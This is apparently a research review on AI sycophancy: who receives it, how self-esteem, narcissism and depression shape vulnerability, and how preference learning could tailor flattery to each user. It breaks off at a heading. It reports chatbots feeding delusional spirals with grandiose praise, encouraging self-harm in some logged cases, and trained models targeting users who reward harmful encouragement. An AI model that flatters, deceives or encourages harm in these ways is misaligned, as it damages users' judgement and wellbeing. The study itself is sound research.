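These accounts are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't show which users are most susceptible. Noshin and colleagues didn't measure anyone's self-esteem, and many of the posts were opinions about other people. The forum also attracts people who feel strongly about ChatGPT.

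### Who receives the most sycophancy

Some users may suffer more from sycophancy simply because they receive more of it, though all users probably receive quite a lot. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers on about 3,000 requests for personal advice. When the models took a clear position on what the user had done or planned to do, they approved 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the humans. These percentages exclude replies that took no clear position, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies.

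The models differed much more when users described potentially harmful behaviour, such as deception. Approval of this behaviour ranged from 22% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. A user's exposure therefore depends partly on which model they use, though these tests date from 2025 and companies have since released newer models.

Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini, published in November 2026, suggest that sycophancy has continued. Without special instructions, the model validated users in 78% of its replies to personal questions and statements, and accepted their assumptions without question in 50%. On three sets of questions about philosophy, politics and language research, its answers matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a model that ignored those views. The researchers also gave it 1,591 conflicts, each described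 once from each side, and in 25% of them it told both people they were not in the wrong.

Exposure also depends on what people talk about and how they describe themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which AI was sycophantic most often when giving relationship advice. Rehani and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic, especially towards users who express vulnerability. A lonely user who often asks about relationships could receive far more sycophancy than someone who uses AI for spreadsheets. A survey might find that lonely users are more affected, even if the same reply would affect lonely and other users equally.

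Experiments can separate exposure from susceptibility by giving different users the same amount of sycophancy. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes one that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is working on. The researchers first ask people how confident they are, then separately vary how far the AI moves its answers towards the user's beliefs and how much it flatters and reassures them. One question is whether people with little confidence or expertise benefit from relying more on a sycophantic AI, while people who already rely on AI too much do not. Confidence about a particular subject is closer to a specific self-view than to self-esteem, so the experiment could be an unusually direct test of whether self-doubt changes how people respond to AI flattery.

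## Who should be expected to be vulnerable, and to what kind of response?

People who think badly of themselves should be harder than most to win over with praise, but easier to harm by agreeing with them. People with inflated opinions of themselves should be vulnerable to both praise and agreement. These predictions come mostly from experiments on how people respond to each other. The AI experiments found almost no differences between users, but they didn't test whether people's opinions of themselves made a difference, so they aren't evidence for or against these predictions.

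### Five kinds of user

Every cell in this table is a prediction about how a form of sycophancy would affect someone.

| Self-view | Praise of the person | Agreement with what they say | Endorsement of what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure and positive** | Pleasant and believable, but changes little | Makes them surer of their opinions | Makes them slower to admit a mistake |
| **Inflated or narcissistic** | Believable even when extravagant, and they want more | Strengthens exaggerated ideas about their talents | Convinces them that other people are at fault |
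| **Uncertain** | May change what they think of themselves | Settles a doubt in whichever direction they were leaning | Tips them into a decision they were unsure of |
| **Negative** | Pleasant at first, then unconvincing | Confirms their self-criticism | Supports choices based on it, such as giving up |
| **Depressed** | Unconvincing, though some may keep asking for it | Confirms hopelessness as well as self-criticism | Supports withdrawal from work or other people |

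The top row has the most support from research on AI. Most people probably have positive self-views, so the average results of AI experiments mostly describe this group. In those experiments, sycophancy made people more confident in their political opinions and less willing to repair a conflict. The evidence for the other rows comes from research about people and a few reports from users.

One person can also belong in several rows, depending on whether the conversation is about something they feel secure or unsure about.

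The prediction for uncertain people comes from a limit on self-verification theory. According to Giesler and colleagues, people try to confirm the self-views they are certain of. Someone who is unsure whether he is clever has little to check a compliment against, so either praise or criticism might persuade him. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), some users of AI companions described a gradual change in how they saw themselves. One felt more confident but couldn't tell whether this came from the AI's "raw affirmation" or from working through personal problems. The change may well have been good for this user, and the account doesn't show how certain the user's self-view was beforehand.

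### Inflated self-views and delusional spirals

The psychologists Morf and Rhodewalt describe narcissism as a grandiose but vulnerable self-concept that leaves people constantly seeking affirmation. They argue that narcissistic people tend to undermine this search because they are insensitive to others and look down on them, so friends eventually stop praising them. A chatbot doesn't stop in this way, so if this theory is right, it could keep affirming a narcissistic user for as long as the user liked.

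The experimental evidence is mostly about criticism. *Psychology researchers uncover how personality relates to rejection of negative feedback* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of 1,744 German adults by Heine, Schmukle and Dufner. Participants took a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The researchers then told them, at random, that they had done better or worse than 80% of a comparison group. People given the bad result rated the test as less valid and its creators as less competent than people given the good result did. This gap was larger among people with high self-esteem and those high in narcissistic admiration (self-importance and pride). It was also larger among people who said they wanted to know their strengths and weaknesses, so users who ask for honesty may still resent it.

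Heine and colleagues interpret the gap as a defence against criticism. But the gap is between people who got good news and people who got bad news, so it could also mean that narcissistic people found the good news especially convincing. Either way, they should find a flattering AI more credible than a critical one. The experiment doesn't show that they would believe extravagant praise, because "better than 80%" is a fairly ordinary compliment.

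In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that extravagant praise was common. In a delusional spiral, as Stanford (2026) describes it, someone presents a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea and the model affirms it, or even helps develop it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to labels assigned by another AI model, the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of replies. One told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

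These logs show what grandiose validation looks like, but they can't show how common it is or who is vulnerable to it. The participants came forward because they believed chatbots had harmed them. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who received the same praise and were unaffected by it. They also had no measure of what participants thought of themselves beforehand, so some may have started with a low opinion of themselves and been thrilled to hear the opposite.

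Conversations tended to last longer after a chatbot attributed grand significance to something, although users who were already absorbed may have prompted those replies. Recognising flattery may not protect users from it. The Decoder reports that Eugene Torres knew his chatbot was flattering him and was still taken in. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions. The test should help show which models behave this way, but finding out which users are vulnerable would require measuring the users.

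### Why doubting praise may not protect people

Low self-esteem might protect people from sycophancy by making them doubt praise. *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships* (van Schie, Whiting and Grenyer, 2024) gives this idea some support but doesn't establish it. The study involved 43 students who reported moderate to high levels of features of borderline personality disorder, a condition that can involve a disturbed sense of self and unstable relationships. Each student gave an interview and then saw 45 one-word judgments of their character, supposedly from a panel of three. One panel member chose mostly positive words such as "kind", another chose mostly negative words such as "boring", and the third chose mostly words in between. The more negative a student's self-view, the lower their mood after the positive words and the less they warmed to the person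 who praised them.

A negative self-view made praise less attractive to students, but self-views made no detectable difference to how they felt about the critic, though a study of 43 people could easily miss a modest effect.

Criticism may harm people who believe it, even if they don't like hearing it, and both the *Crossfire* experiment and Gregg's studies suggest that people with negative self-views do believe it. Swann and Gregg disagree about whether such people want criticism, but both would expect them to believe a chatbot that agreed they were failures. People judge both praise and criticism by comparing them with what they already think of themselves, so someone whose self-view makes them doubt "you're brilliant" should be likely to believe "you're right, you aren't very good at this."

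Agreement that only repeats what a person already believes can still make them more certain of it. Sycophantic chatbots had this effect on political opinions, and they might have it on self-criticism too. Greater certainty could also change what people do. A student who suspects that she is stupid may drop out of her course only when something seems to confirm it.

A better objection is that a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence. The critics in the psychology experiments had supposedly formed their own opinions, whereas a chatbot that agrees with a user has just learned which answer the user expects. A careful user would discount its agreement, just as the doubtful essay writer discounts praise from a chatbot that praises everybody. But it isn't clear that many people are this careful. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people found a neutral chatbot, if anything, more authentic when it changed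 its position to agree with them.

Low self-esteem therefore probably changes which kind of sycophancy affects a person most. Whether it makes them more or less vulnerable overall depends on how often models agree with self-criticism and how much harm that does, and existing experiments don't settle either question.

### Three replies to "I'm a failure"

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has missed another deadline and is a complete failure. The chatbot could praise her talent and call the setback a chance to learn. Friends often offer similar comfort, but it doesn't always help. In 2014 the psychologist Denise Marigold and her co-authors studied how people with low self-esteem respond to such comfort, which they called positive reframing. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives the example "at least you learned something" and contrasts it with "negative validation",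 such as "that really sucks". People with low self-esteem often resisted the reframing and usually preferred the validation, according to Medical Xpress' *Not everyone wants cheering up* (2014). Hoplock and colleagues add that such people felt worse about the relationship when they told someone about a failure and got a vote of confidence.

In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote each account more constructively in the writer's own voice. Negative emotion fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. Participants felt that the new version was closer to who they wanted to be (up 0.61 points) but much less true to who they currently were (down 1.29). One participant found it so positive that it made their "dark side seem even darker".

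This looks like the familiar difference between enjoying a favourable description and believing it. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement in mood might have come from time passing after the writing. No participant reported a current mental health diagnosis, and the researchers didn't compare people with high and low self-esteem.

If the chatbot instead agreed with the user that she keeps failing, she would probably believe it and feel worse, though she might also feel understood. This reply is easy to confuse with negative validation, which accepts her feelings without accepting that she is a failure, as in "It's miserable to miss a deadline you worked hard for." Marigold's results support only negative validation. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Medical Xpress describes negative validation as treating people's actions, as well as their feelings,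 as reasonable, and a chatbot that told her it was reasonable to give up would endorse a decision she might regret.

The chatbot could also ask her what went wrong and whether a missed deadline really makes someone a failure. This would question the insult without asking her to believe a compliment. But she might not notice the disagreement. When users state something false, models may mix affirming phrases and hedges into their corrections, which *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues can lead to misunderstandings. If the reply first told her she was right to be upset and only later questioned the word "failure", it might sound like agreement. That research concerns factual errors, though, which a model can correct more plainly than someone's opinion of herself.

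### Depression and the search for reassurance

Psychologists disagree about what depressed people want to hear. James Coyne and Thomas Joiner have argued that depressed people want reassurance, but ask for it so often and so awkwardly that they drive others away. Giesler and colleagues argue that depressed people look for criticism that fits how they see themselves. But their experiment offered participants one choice between two strangers' opinions, which doesn't show what depressed people would ask a friend for at a bad moment.

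Both could be true of the same person. A woman who asks whether she is a terrible mother, and doubts the answer when told she is a wonderful one, has a reason to ask again. Her friends may tire of reassuring her, but a chatbot could continue all night. That might prolong her doubts, although it would also spare her friendships. No AI experiment described here has tested this. The closest evidence is a complaint from a user with health anxiety, quoted by Noshin and colleagues. ChatGPT gave this user the illness statistics they asked for, offered more, and left them "stuck in the cycle".

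Models treat users more carefully when users say they are ill. *Safer for Whom?* tested three open-weight models on 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum. When the researchers added a short biography that disclosed an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100, and replies became less likely to reinforce users' negative beliefs about themselves. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the prompt contained only the question as when it also included a biography of any kind.

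The models' safety scores were lower when users gave a high body mass index, by about 15 points in two of them and 25 in the third. People who only hint at how badly they think of themselves, or who don't fit the stereotype of their illness, may therefore be at greater risk than people who name their illness.

Moore and colleagues also found 69 messages in their logs in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66% of these cases. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. These figures come from the same unusual group of users, so they don't show how often chatbots respond this way in general.

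### Would people respond to a chatbot in the same way?

A chatbot can't leave its user, so the risk of rejection should be low and self-verification should be stronger. But it isn't known whether users see it that way, and some probably don't feel secure in the relationship. Participants in Moore and colleagues' study often believed that their chatbot was unique and conscious, and worried that it would be erased.

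Among couples, Ashokkumar and Swann report self-verification only in marriages, so it also may not extend to chatbots. Many users may not care whether a chatbot praises or criticizes them. One participant in *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), which studied chatbots made to resemble their users, said the bot "does not actually care and is just programmed to respond". Someone who feels this way might get little from its praise and no sense of confirmation from its criticism, but the comment doesn't show how this attitude changes a user's response to flattery.

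People with negative self-views chose admirers when they were hurried or distracted, so users in that state should be more drawn to praise from AI. Many people probably chat with AI while doing something else, but the experiments on AI flattery didn't measure how attentive users were. The effect should matter less for heavy users, who have more time to reconsider. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

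### An experiment that could test the predictions

Researchers could test these predictions by varying praise and agreement separately. They would need to measure participants' self-views at least several days before the conversation with the AI. They should ask about a specific ability, such as writing, about overall self-esteem, and about how sure people are of these self-views. They should also measure narcissism and symptoms of depression.

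Each participant would then show a chatbot something they had written, say what they thought of it, and get a reply from one of three versions of the chatbot, chosen at random. The first would praise every writer, the second would agree with the writer's own opinion, good or bad, and the third would discuss the text without judging it. Comparing the first two depends on the people who think they write badly, because confident writers would get a favorable reply from both.

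The neutral version could start from the objective assistant used by Naveed and Fain, who instructed it to keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. But that assistant may have seemed cold, so all three versions should be equally warm. Other readers could check the replies with Rehani and colleagues' scale, which separates uncritical agreement from obsequiousness.

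The researchers should separately measure whether people like a reply, believe it and come back for more. Participants could rate right away how much they liked the reply, say how accurate it was, and rate their own writing again a few days later. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning by about half a point in live chats, but it would be better to record which version people actually went back to. Half the participants should judge accuracy before reporting their mood, since the order of these questions mattered in the experiment by Swann and colleagues.

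The table shows which version each theory predicts that people who think they write badly would favour.

| | Like more | Believe more | Return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-enhancement** | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| **Self-verification** | Praise, at least at first | Agreement | Agreement |
| **Gregg's theory** | Praise | Agreement | Agreement, if they want an assessment |
| **Reassurance seeking, if depressed** | Praise | No clear prediction | Praise, repeatedly |

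The researchers could test Swann's theory against Gregg's by inviting half the participants back for feedback on a new essay and the other half for a chat about something unrelated. If Gregg is right, people invited to the unrelated chat have no reason to choose the agreeing version, because they won't learn anything about themselves from the chat.

The experiment would need about 1,400 people to detect a difference between two versions that is 0.3 standard deviations larger for people with negative self-views than for people with positive ones. With all three versions, it would need about 2,100. Both figures come from the same calculation as in the previous section.

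It would also be wrong to have a chatbot tell severely depressed people that they are failures. The researchers could restrict the experiment to people with mild doubts about their writing and explain the deception afterwards, but this wouldn't test the predictions about depression. They could instead ask depressed people to judge replies addressed to someone else, although people may find criticism less convincing when it isn't about them.

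## How could learning from preferences tailor flattery or criticism to each user?

A model trained on users' choices could praise one user and criticise another if some users picked critical replies more often than flattering ones and the training kept those users' choices separate from everyone else's. Developers usually pool the choices, and a model trained on pooled choices tends to give everyone what the majority prefers.

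### From choices to rewards

Preference learning usually starts with comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same message and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model so that the differences between its scores, written r, predict people's choices. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

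If two responses have the same score, the formula predicts people will pick each half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, it predicts they will pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting the model works backwards from choices to scores, so if people pick A over B 73% of the time, A's score has to be 1 point higher than B's.

The developers next train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. They need the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a chatbot can score well with responses people wouldn't prefer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta model partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users gave its replies. When they optimized too strongly for these reactions,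 the model started ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

In mathematical terms, the training tries to maximise the average reward minus τ times the distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and τ is the penalty weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem:

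new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ)

A small τ lets training change the model a lot. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution is good enough to predict the direction in which a model will change.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot can answer an essay with either praise or criticism, and does each half the time before training. Seventy percent of users choose praise over criticism 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose it 40% of the time. The penalty weight is 0.5. All these numbers are invented.

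If the developers pool everyone's choices, the share that go to praise is

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, praise must score ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75 points more than criticism. Dividing the unrounded difference by the penalty weight of 0.5 gives about 1.51. The odds of praise after training are therefore e^1.51 ≈ 4.5 to 1, so the pooled model praises each user about 82% of the time.

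If the model starts out equally likely to give either response and the penalty weight is 0.5, training squares the preference odds. The table shows the same calculation for a user-specific model, which learns from each group separately.

| Choices used for training | Users choose praise | Odds of praise before squaring | Odds after squaring | Model praises | Model criticises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
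| **Everyone's** | 68% | 2.13 | 4.52 | 82% | 18% |
| **First group's** | 80% | 4.00 | 16.00 | 94% | 6% |
| **Second group's** | 40% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 31% | 69% |

The pooled model gives the second group far more praise than they would choose. The user-specific model corrects this but overshoots, giving criticism 69% of the time to people who chose it 60% of the time. A lighter penalty exaggerates their preference further, and at a penalty weight of 0.1 the model criticises them 98% of the time.

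So a lot depends on whether the second group chooses praise more or less than half the time. If they chose it 55% of the time, the user-specific model would praise them 60% of the time at the original penalty weight and 88% if the weight were lowered to 0.1. Stronger training would give them more praise, even though they would still be less keen on it than the first group. We can't tell from the psychology which side of 50% to expect, since people with low self-esteem were close to indifferent on average when they sought feedback.

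Some systems skip the second round of training. They have the model write several replies and show the user the one with the highest score. Suppose the model writes four replies, each equally likely to be flattering or critical, and every critical reply scores slightly above every flattering one. The user then sees criticism unless all four replies are flattering, so even someone who only slightly prefers criticism gets it 15 times in 16, or 94% of the time.

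### Working out what each user prefers

The example assumed that the system already knew which group each user was in. A real system has to infer this from what users do, and it can't easily train a separate reward model for each one. Training a separate model typically takes thousands of data points per user, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Newer methods therefore share most of the reward model between users and learn only a small part for each person.

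Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a second network that reads a few of a user's past comparisons. It summarises them as a short list of numbers, z, along with how uncertain those numbers are. The reward model then uses z when it scores a response:

P(A over B, for this user) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

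The researchers train both networks together on comparisons from many users. Without any retraining, a new user then only has to answer a few questions, between two and eight in the main language test.

In that test, one type of simulated user preferred helpful responses and another preferred honest ones. A pooled reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted their choices correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the new method was correct 75% of the time. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%. Poddar and colleagues had removed comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary data. They tested the reward model on language but did not train a chatbot with it.

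Personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback is a general name for training of this kind. In an approach by Li and colleagues, which Poddar and colleagues describe, the system stores a fixed representation of each user and gives it to the reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues instead write a user's reward as a weighted sum of features that all users share:

r(response, user) = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … 

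Each φ scores the response on one feature, such as how formal it is, and each λ is the weight this user puts on that feature. If one feature measured how complimentary the response is, the confident essay writer might get a positive weight on it and the doubtful writer a negative one. *LoRe* (2025) uses a similar sum, while *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a shared reward model to adapt well after a few comparisons.

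Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time. That is impressive for so little data, but the method had mostly learned stylistic features, such as formality and length. Fifteen comparisons may not reveal how someone feels about praise.

In the invented example, ten comparisons between praise and criticism would be enough to place most users correctly. A system that assigned each user to the more probable group would misplace about 3% of the first group and 17% of the second. The misplaced members of the second group are those who happen to pick praise six or more times out of ten. The system would then praise them 94% of the time, more than the pooled model would have.

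The simplest way to personalize a reward model is to include the user's past comparisons in its input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether this works by swapping the labels, so that every response the user had chosen was marked as rejected and vice versa. About 86% of the reward models' initially correct predictions stayed the same. Including the past comparisons greatly improved accuracy in training, so the models did use them, but they may have picked up the topics instead of the user's preferences. A model like this might treat someone who always chose criticism much like someone who always chose praise.

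Wang and colleagues' alternative adjusts a small set of the model's weights for each user. Each past comparison shifts these weights to favour the response the user chose over the one they rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

A system may not need users to compare responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes one that chose among 64 candidate responses using only a profile of the user's past content. It did about as well as Poddar and colleagues' method, judged by how closely the wording matched a reference text. Matching wording is a poor measure of whether people like a response, but the result suggests that a system could tailor its replies to someone who had never rated anything. If people's writing reveals how they see themselves, it could tailor praise too.

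### Memory, profiles and settings

Chatbots can also adapt to users without learning a reward for each one. A memory feature might save the note "thinks he is a bad writer" and add it to the text the model reads before its next reply. The note doesn't change the model's weights, so the model's general training determines how it uses the note. A model that has learned from many users' pooled choices to agree with people might agree with this user's self-criticism, even though he has never shown that he likes that kind of agreement.

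*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, also checks whether they confirm false memories that a user claims to share with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

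Settings let users describe what they want in their own words. This gives them more control, though people may not be good at describing their preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues compared instructions that people had written for themselves with rewards learned from their choices. Responses based on the instructions beat ordinary responses 62% of the time, compared with 77% for rewards learned from five choices and 80% for ten. An AI model judged these responses in place of the users, so we can't be sure the users would have agreed.

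Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, expects developers to combine the two approaches, using instructions and memory for the immediate context and training for lasting preferences. The doubtful writer's profile might then include a note asking for honest feedback, while his learned reward favours something else.

### Ratings, choices and return visits

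So far, "preference" has meant a choice between two replies. Developers can also train a model on ratings, reactions, or whether people come back, and the model could learn different things about the same person from each. The table is an inference from psychology, because none of these training methods included a measure of how users saw themselves.

| What the developers record | What it may mostly reflect | What a model might learn about someone with a negative self-view |
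|---|---|---|
| **Quick ratings and reactions** | How pleasant the reply felt | To praise them, as it would most people |
| **Considered choices between replies** | Which reply seemed accurate | To agree with their self-criticism |
| **Return visits** | Habit, convenience or a need for reassurance | Hard to predict |

Suppose someone in the second group rates praise above criticism 60% of the time but, given time to think, chooses praise only 40% of the time. With the same penalty weight as before, a model that learned correctly from his ratings would praise him 69% of the time, while one that learned correctly from his choices would praise him 31% of the time.

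The prediction for ratings rests mainly on the finding that praise cheered people up whatever they thought of themselves. Training on Love reactions also seems to make models warmer. The model that Han and colleagues trained most strongly on these reactions got 28% more of them, and its tone became noticeably more positive and bubbly. Users often gave Love reactions as a friendly way to end a conversation, so the reactions probably reflected warmth more than accuracy.

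Ratings may also reward a chatbot for agreeing with a user's self-doubt. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the ratings, along with other changes, had probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, and that the model had validated users' doubts and reinforced their negative emotions as well as flattering them. Someone who gives a thumbs-up because a chatbot seems to understand them could be rewarding it for agreeing that things are hopeless.

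Choices don't always reflect what people believe about themselves, either. In the experiments that hurried some participants, people with negative self-views chose their critics only if they had time to think. A user who clicks on one of two replies to get on with a conversation may be more like the hurried participants. If so, his choices would favour praise, as his ratings do.

Return visits are the hardest to interpret. Han and colleagues found that people who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Giving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay. The researchers also warn that retention is difficult to predict from individual responses because it depends on many other things.

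People can also return to something they don't much like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they really want. In the model, a platform that measures only how long people stay can keep making changes that increase their use while they get less out of it, until they suddenly quit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) separates people's enjoyment of an AI companion from their motivation to use it, because the two may change differently over time.

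This matters because companies pay attention to how much people use their products. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help more if satisfaction meant how people felt about their use on reflection than if it meant whether they came back.

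### What would have to be true

A model can only tailor its praise to someone whose preferences are reasonably stable. To simulate users who sometimes contradict themselves, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the answers their method relied on. It still beat earlier methods when a quarter of the answers were reversed, but did no better than a model pooled across users when half were. Gârbacea accepts that some preferences change with mood and context, and argues that systems should learn to separate these from lasting ones.

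Preferences about praise also depend on the topic. The women in Swann's computer study wanted favorable feedback about their strengths and unfavorable feedback about their weaknesses, though the second preference was less clear. A reward model that gave each woman a single weight for praise would get one of these preferences wrong. To get both right, it would need a separate weight for each topic, and so more data about each person.

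That data may be scarce. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages in Han and colleagues' study received a Love reaction, so an average user would have to read about 10,000 replies to leave ten. The reactions tended to cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and a Love reaction to a good recommendation would reveal little about how someone responds to praise. Reward models that haven't learned about individuals can't replace this data. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether they can pick the response a particular person would prefer, several scored between about 49% and 75%, depending on the model and the subject. Developers can get more data from behaviour such as whether the user continues the conversation, but that is even harder to interpret as a response to praise.

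Tailoring does harm only if users' preferences also conflict with their interests. The doubtful writer might choose criticism because it improves his essays, in which case a model that criticises him is helping him. Or he might choose it because it matches his low opinion of himself, and then stop writing. The reward model would give criticism the same score in both cases, since it is trained on his choices without the reasons for them.

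People may find it hard to correct a system that has learned the wrong thing. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who try to steer an algorithm by choosing what to engage with. They struggle when the content that holds their attention longest isn't what benefits them most, especially when other users have shaped the algorithm's default behaviour.

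Personalization might also increase sycophancy among people who think well of themselves. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the message themselves, because any mistake in it is then their own. If they are right, personalized training would inherently favour agreement, because it learns mainly from people judging replies to their own messages.

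### Learning a wish for honest criticism

The same methods could make a chatbot more honest with people who want honesty. One of the two types of simulated user in Poddar and colleagues' test preferred honest responses, and their method could often identify a user's type. Gârbacea adds that people have preferences about their preferences, such as not wanting to hear only what they already believe, and that a personalized model could learn these too. A pooled model can't adapt to a minority in this way. In the invented example, it would flatter the second group 82% of the time even if everyone in it wanted to write better.

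Some data suggests that people don't always reward validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices and found that people preferred the more agreeable response by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. In the dataset with the smallest margin, which drew on people in five countries, people favoured the less agreeable response by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. The published figures don't separate boasting from self-criticism, so we can't tell which kind of claim people wanted the model to resist.

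Users who want honesty can make the same choices as users who want their beliefs about themselves confirmed. If a writer who doubts his ability submits only bad essays, he will choose criticism whichever he wants. When he submits a good essay, he should prefer accurate praise if he wants the truth, but criticism if he wants confirmation. A system that had seen only his choices about bad essays might learn that he likes criticism and then criticize his good essays unfairly.

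Developers could avoid this by asking him to choose between deserved praise and undeserved criticism. Shenfeld and colleagues' method already picks the comparisons it is least certain about, which let it learn as much from 15 answers as it otherwise would have from more than 40. But the system would need accurate judgments of which of his essays were good. It couldn't get these from a model like the one Naveed and Fain tested, whose feedback nearly always became less favourable when users said they disliked a piece of writing.

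## Have AI systems been observed adapting to individual users in this way?

Researchers have observed only parts of this adaptation. AI models can often infer a user's personality or politics, but there is less evidence on whether they can infer how users see themselves. Models often become more sycophantic when they are given information about a user. In simulations, models trained on users' ratings have learned to identify the few users who reward harmful encouragement and to treat everyone else normally. No experiment described here followed real users through the whole process, in which a user's self-view leads a model to flatter or criticise them.

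### Guessing who the user is and what they want

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, for an average of 90 queries each. They then had two models describe each student's personality and political views based on the conversations. Most students rated the descriptions as somewhat or very accurate, and the models did better on personality than on politics. GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of political views were somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. Jain and colleagues also cite Peters and Matz, who found that models can infer personality traits from conversations of only 15 turns.

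Students' ratings probably make the personality guesses look more accurate than they were, because people tend to accept vague, favourable descriptions of themselves. The ratings are especially hard to interpret for someone with a negative self-view, who might reject a kind description that all their friends would agree with. A model may not need to infer a user's self-view, because some users state it directly, for example by writing "I've always been a terrible writer."

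Models can also adapt by guessing what someone wants from a particular message. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to score how much the sender of each message was seeking validation, emotional support, information and so on. Three people scored 90 of the same messages. Given one message that people had scored high and one they had scored low, the largest models would rank the two correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

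The models often assumed that people wanted approval. When they described in their own words why users asked for personal advice, their most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation." The more a model assumed that a user wanted emotional support, the more validating its next reply tended to be (r = .62). Cheng and colleagues then located patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked these assumptions. Replies became more validating when they strengthened the pattern for "wants emotional support" and less validating when they weakened it. This is better evidence than the correlation that the assumptions affect the replies, though the researchers note that the patterns might partly reflect the wording of the messages. Changing the patterns had only weak effects on whether models agreed with factual errors.

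*Social Priors* (2026) repeated the correlational test on 300 requests for advice and found a weaker link. The correlation was .31 for the original model, between .15 and .35 for three altered versions, and absent in a fourth, which the researchers called antisocial.

Models may also overestimate how much approval people want from them. For messages worded to hint at a wish for validation, people expected mainly emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time if the message was to another person and 58% if it was to an AI. Different questions could account for some of the gap, because the first group judged what somebody else was seeking, while the second imagined asking the AI themselves. In a second test with more similar questions, people again expected more information and practical help from AI than from other people.

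All this shows models adapting to individual messages rather than to particular people. Even a model with no memory of a user would give a lot of validation to someone who often sounds in need of comfort. But the label "seeking validation" is too broad to predict what kind of validation they would get, because a model that applied it to "I am stupid" could either contradict the insult or agree with it.

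### Does knowing the user increase sycophancy?

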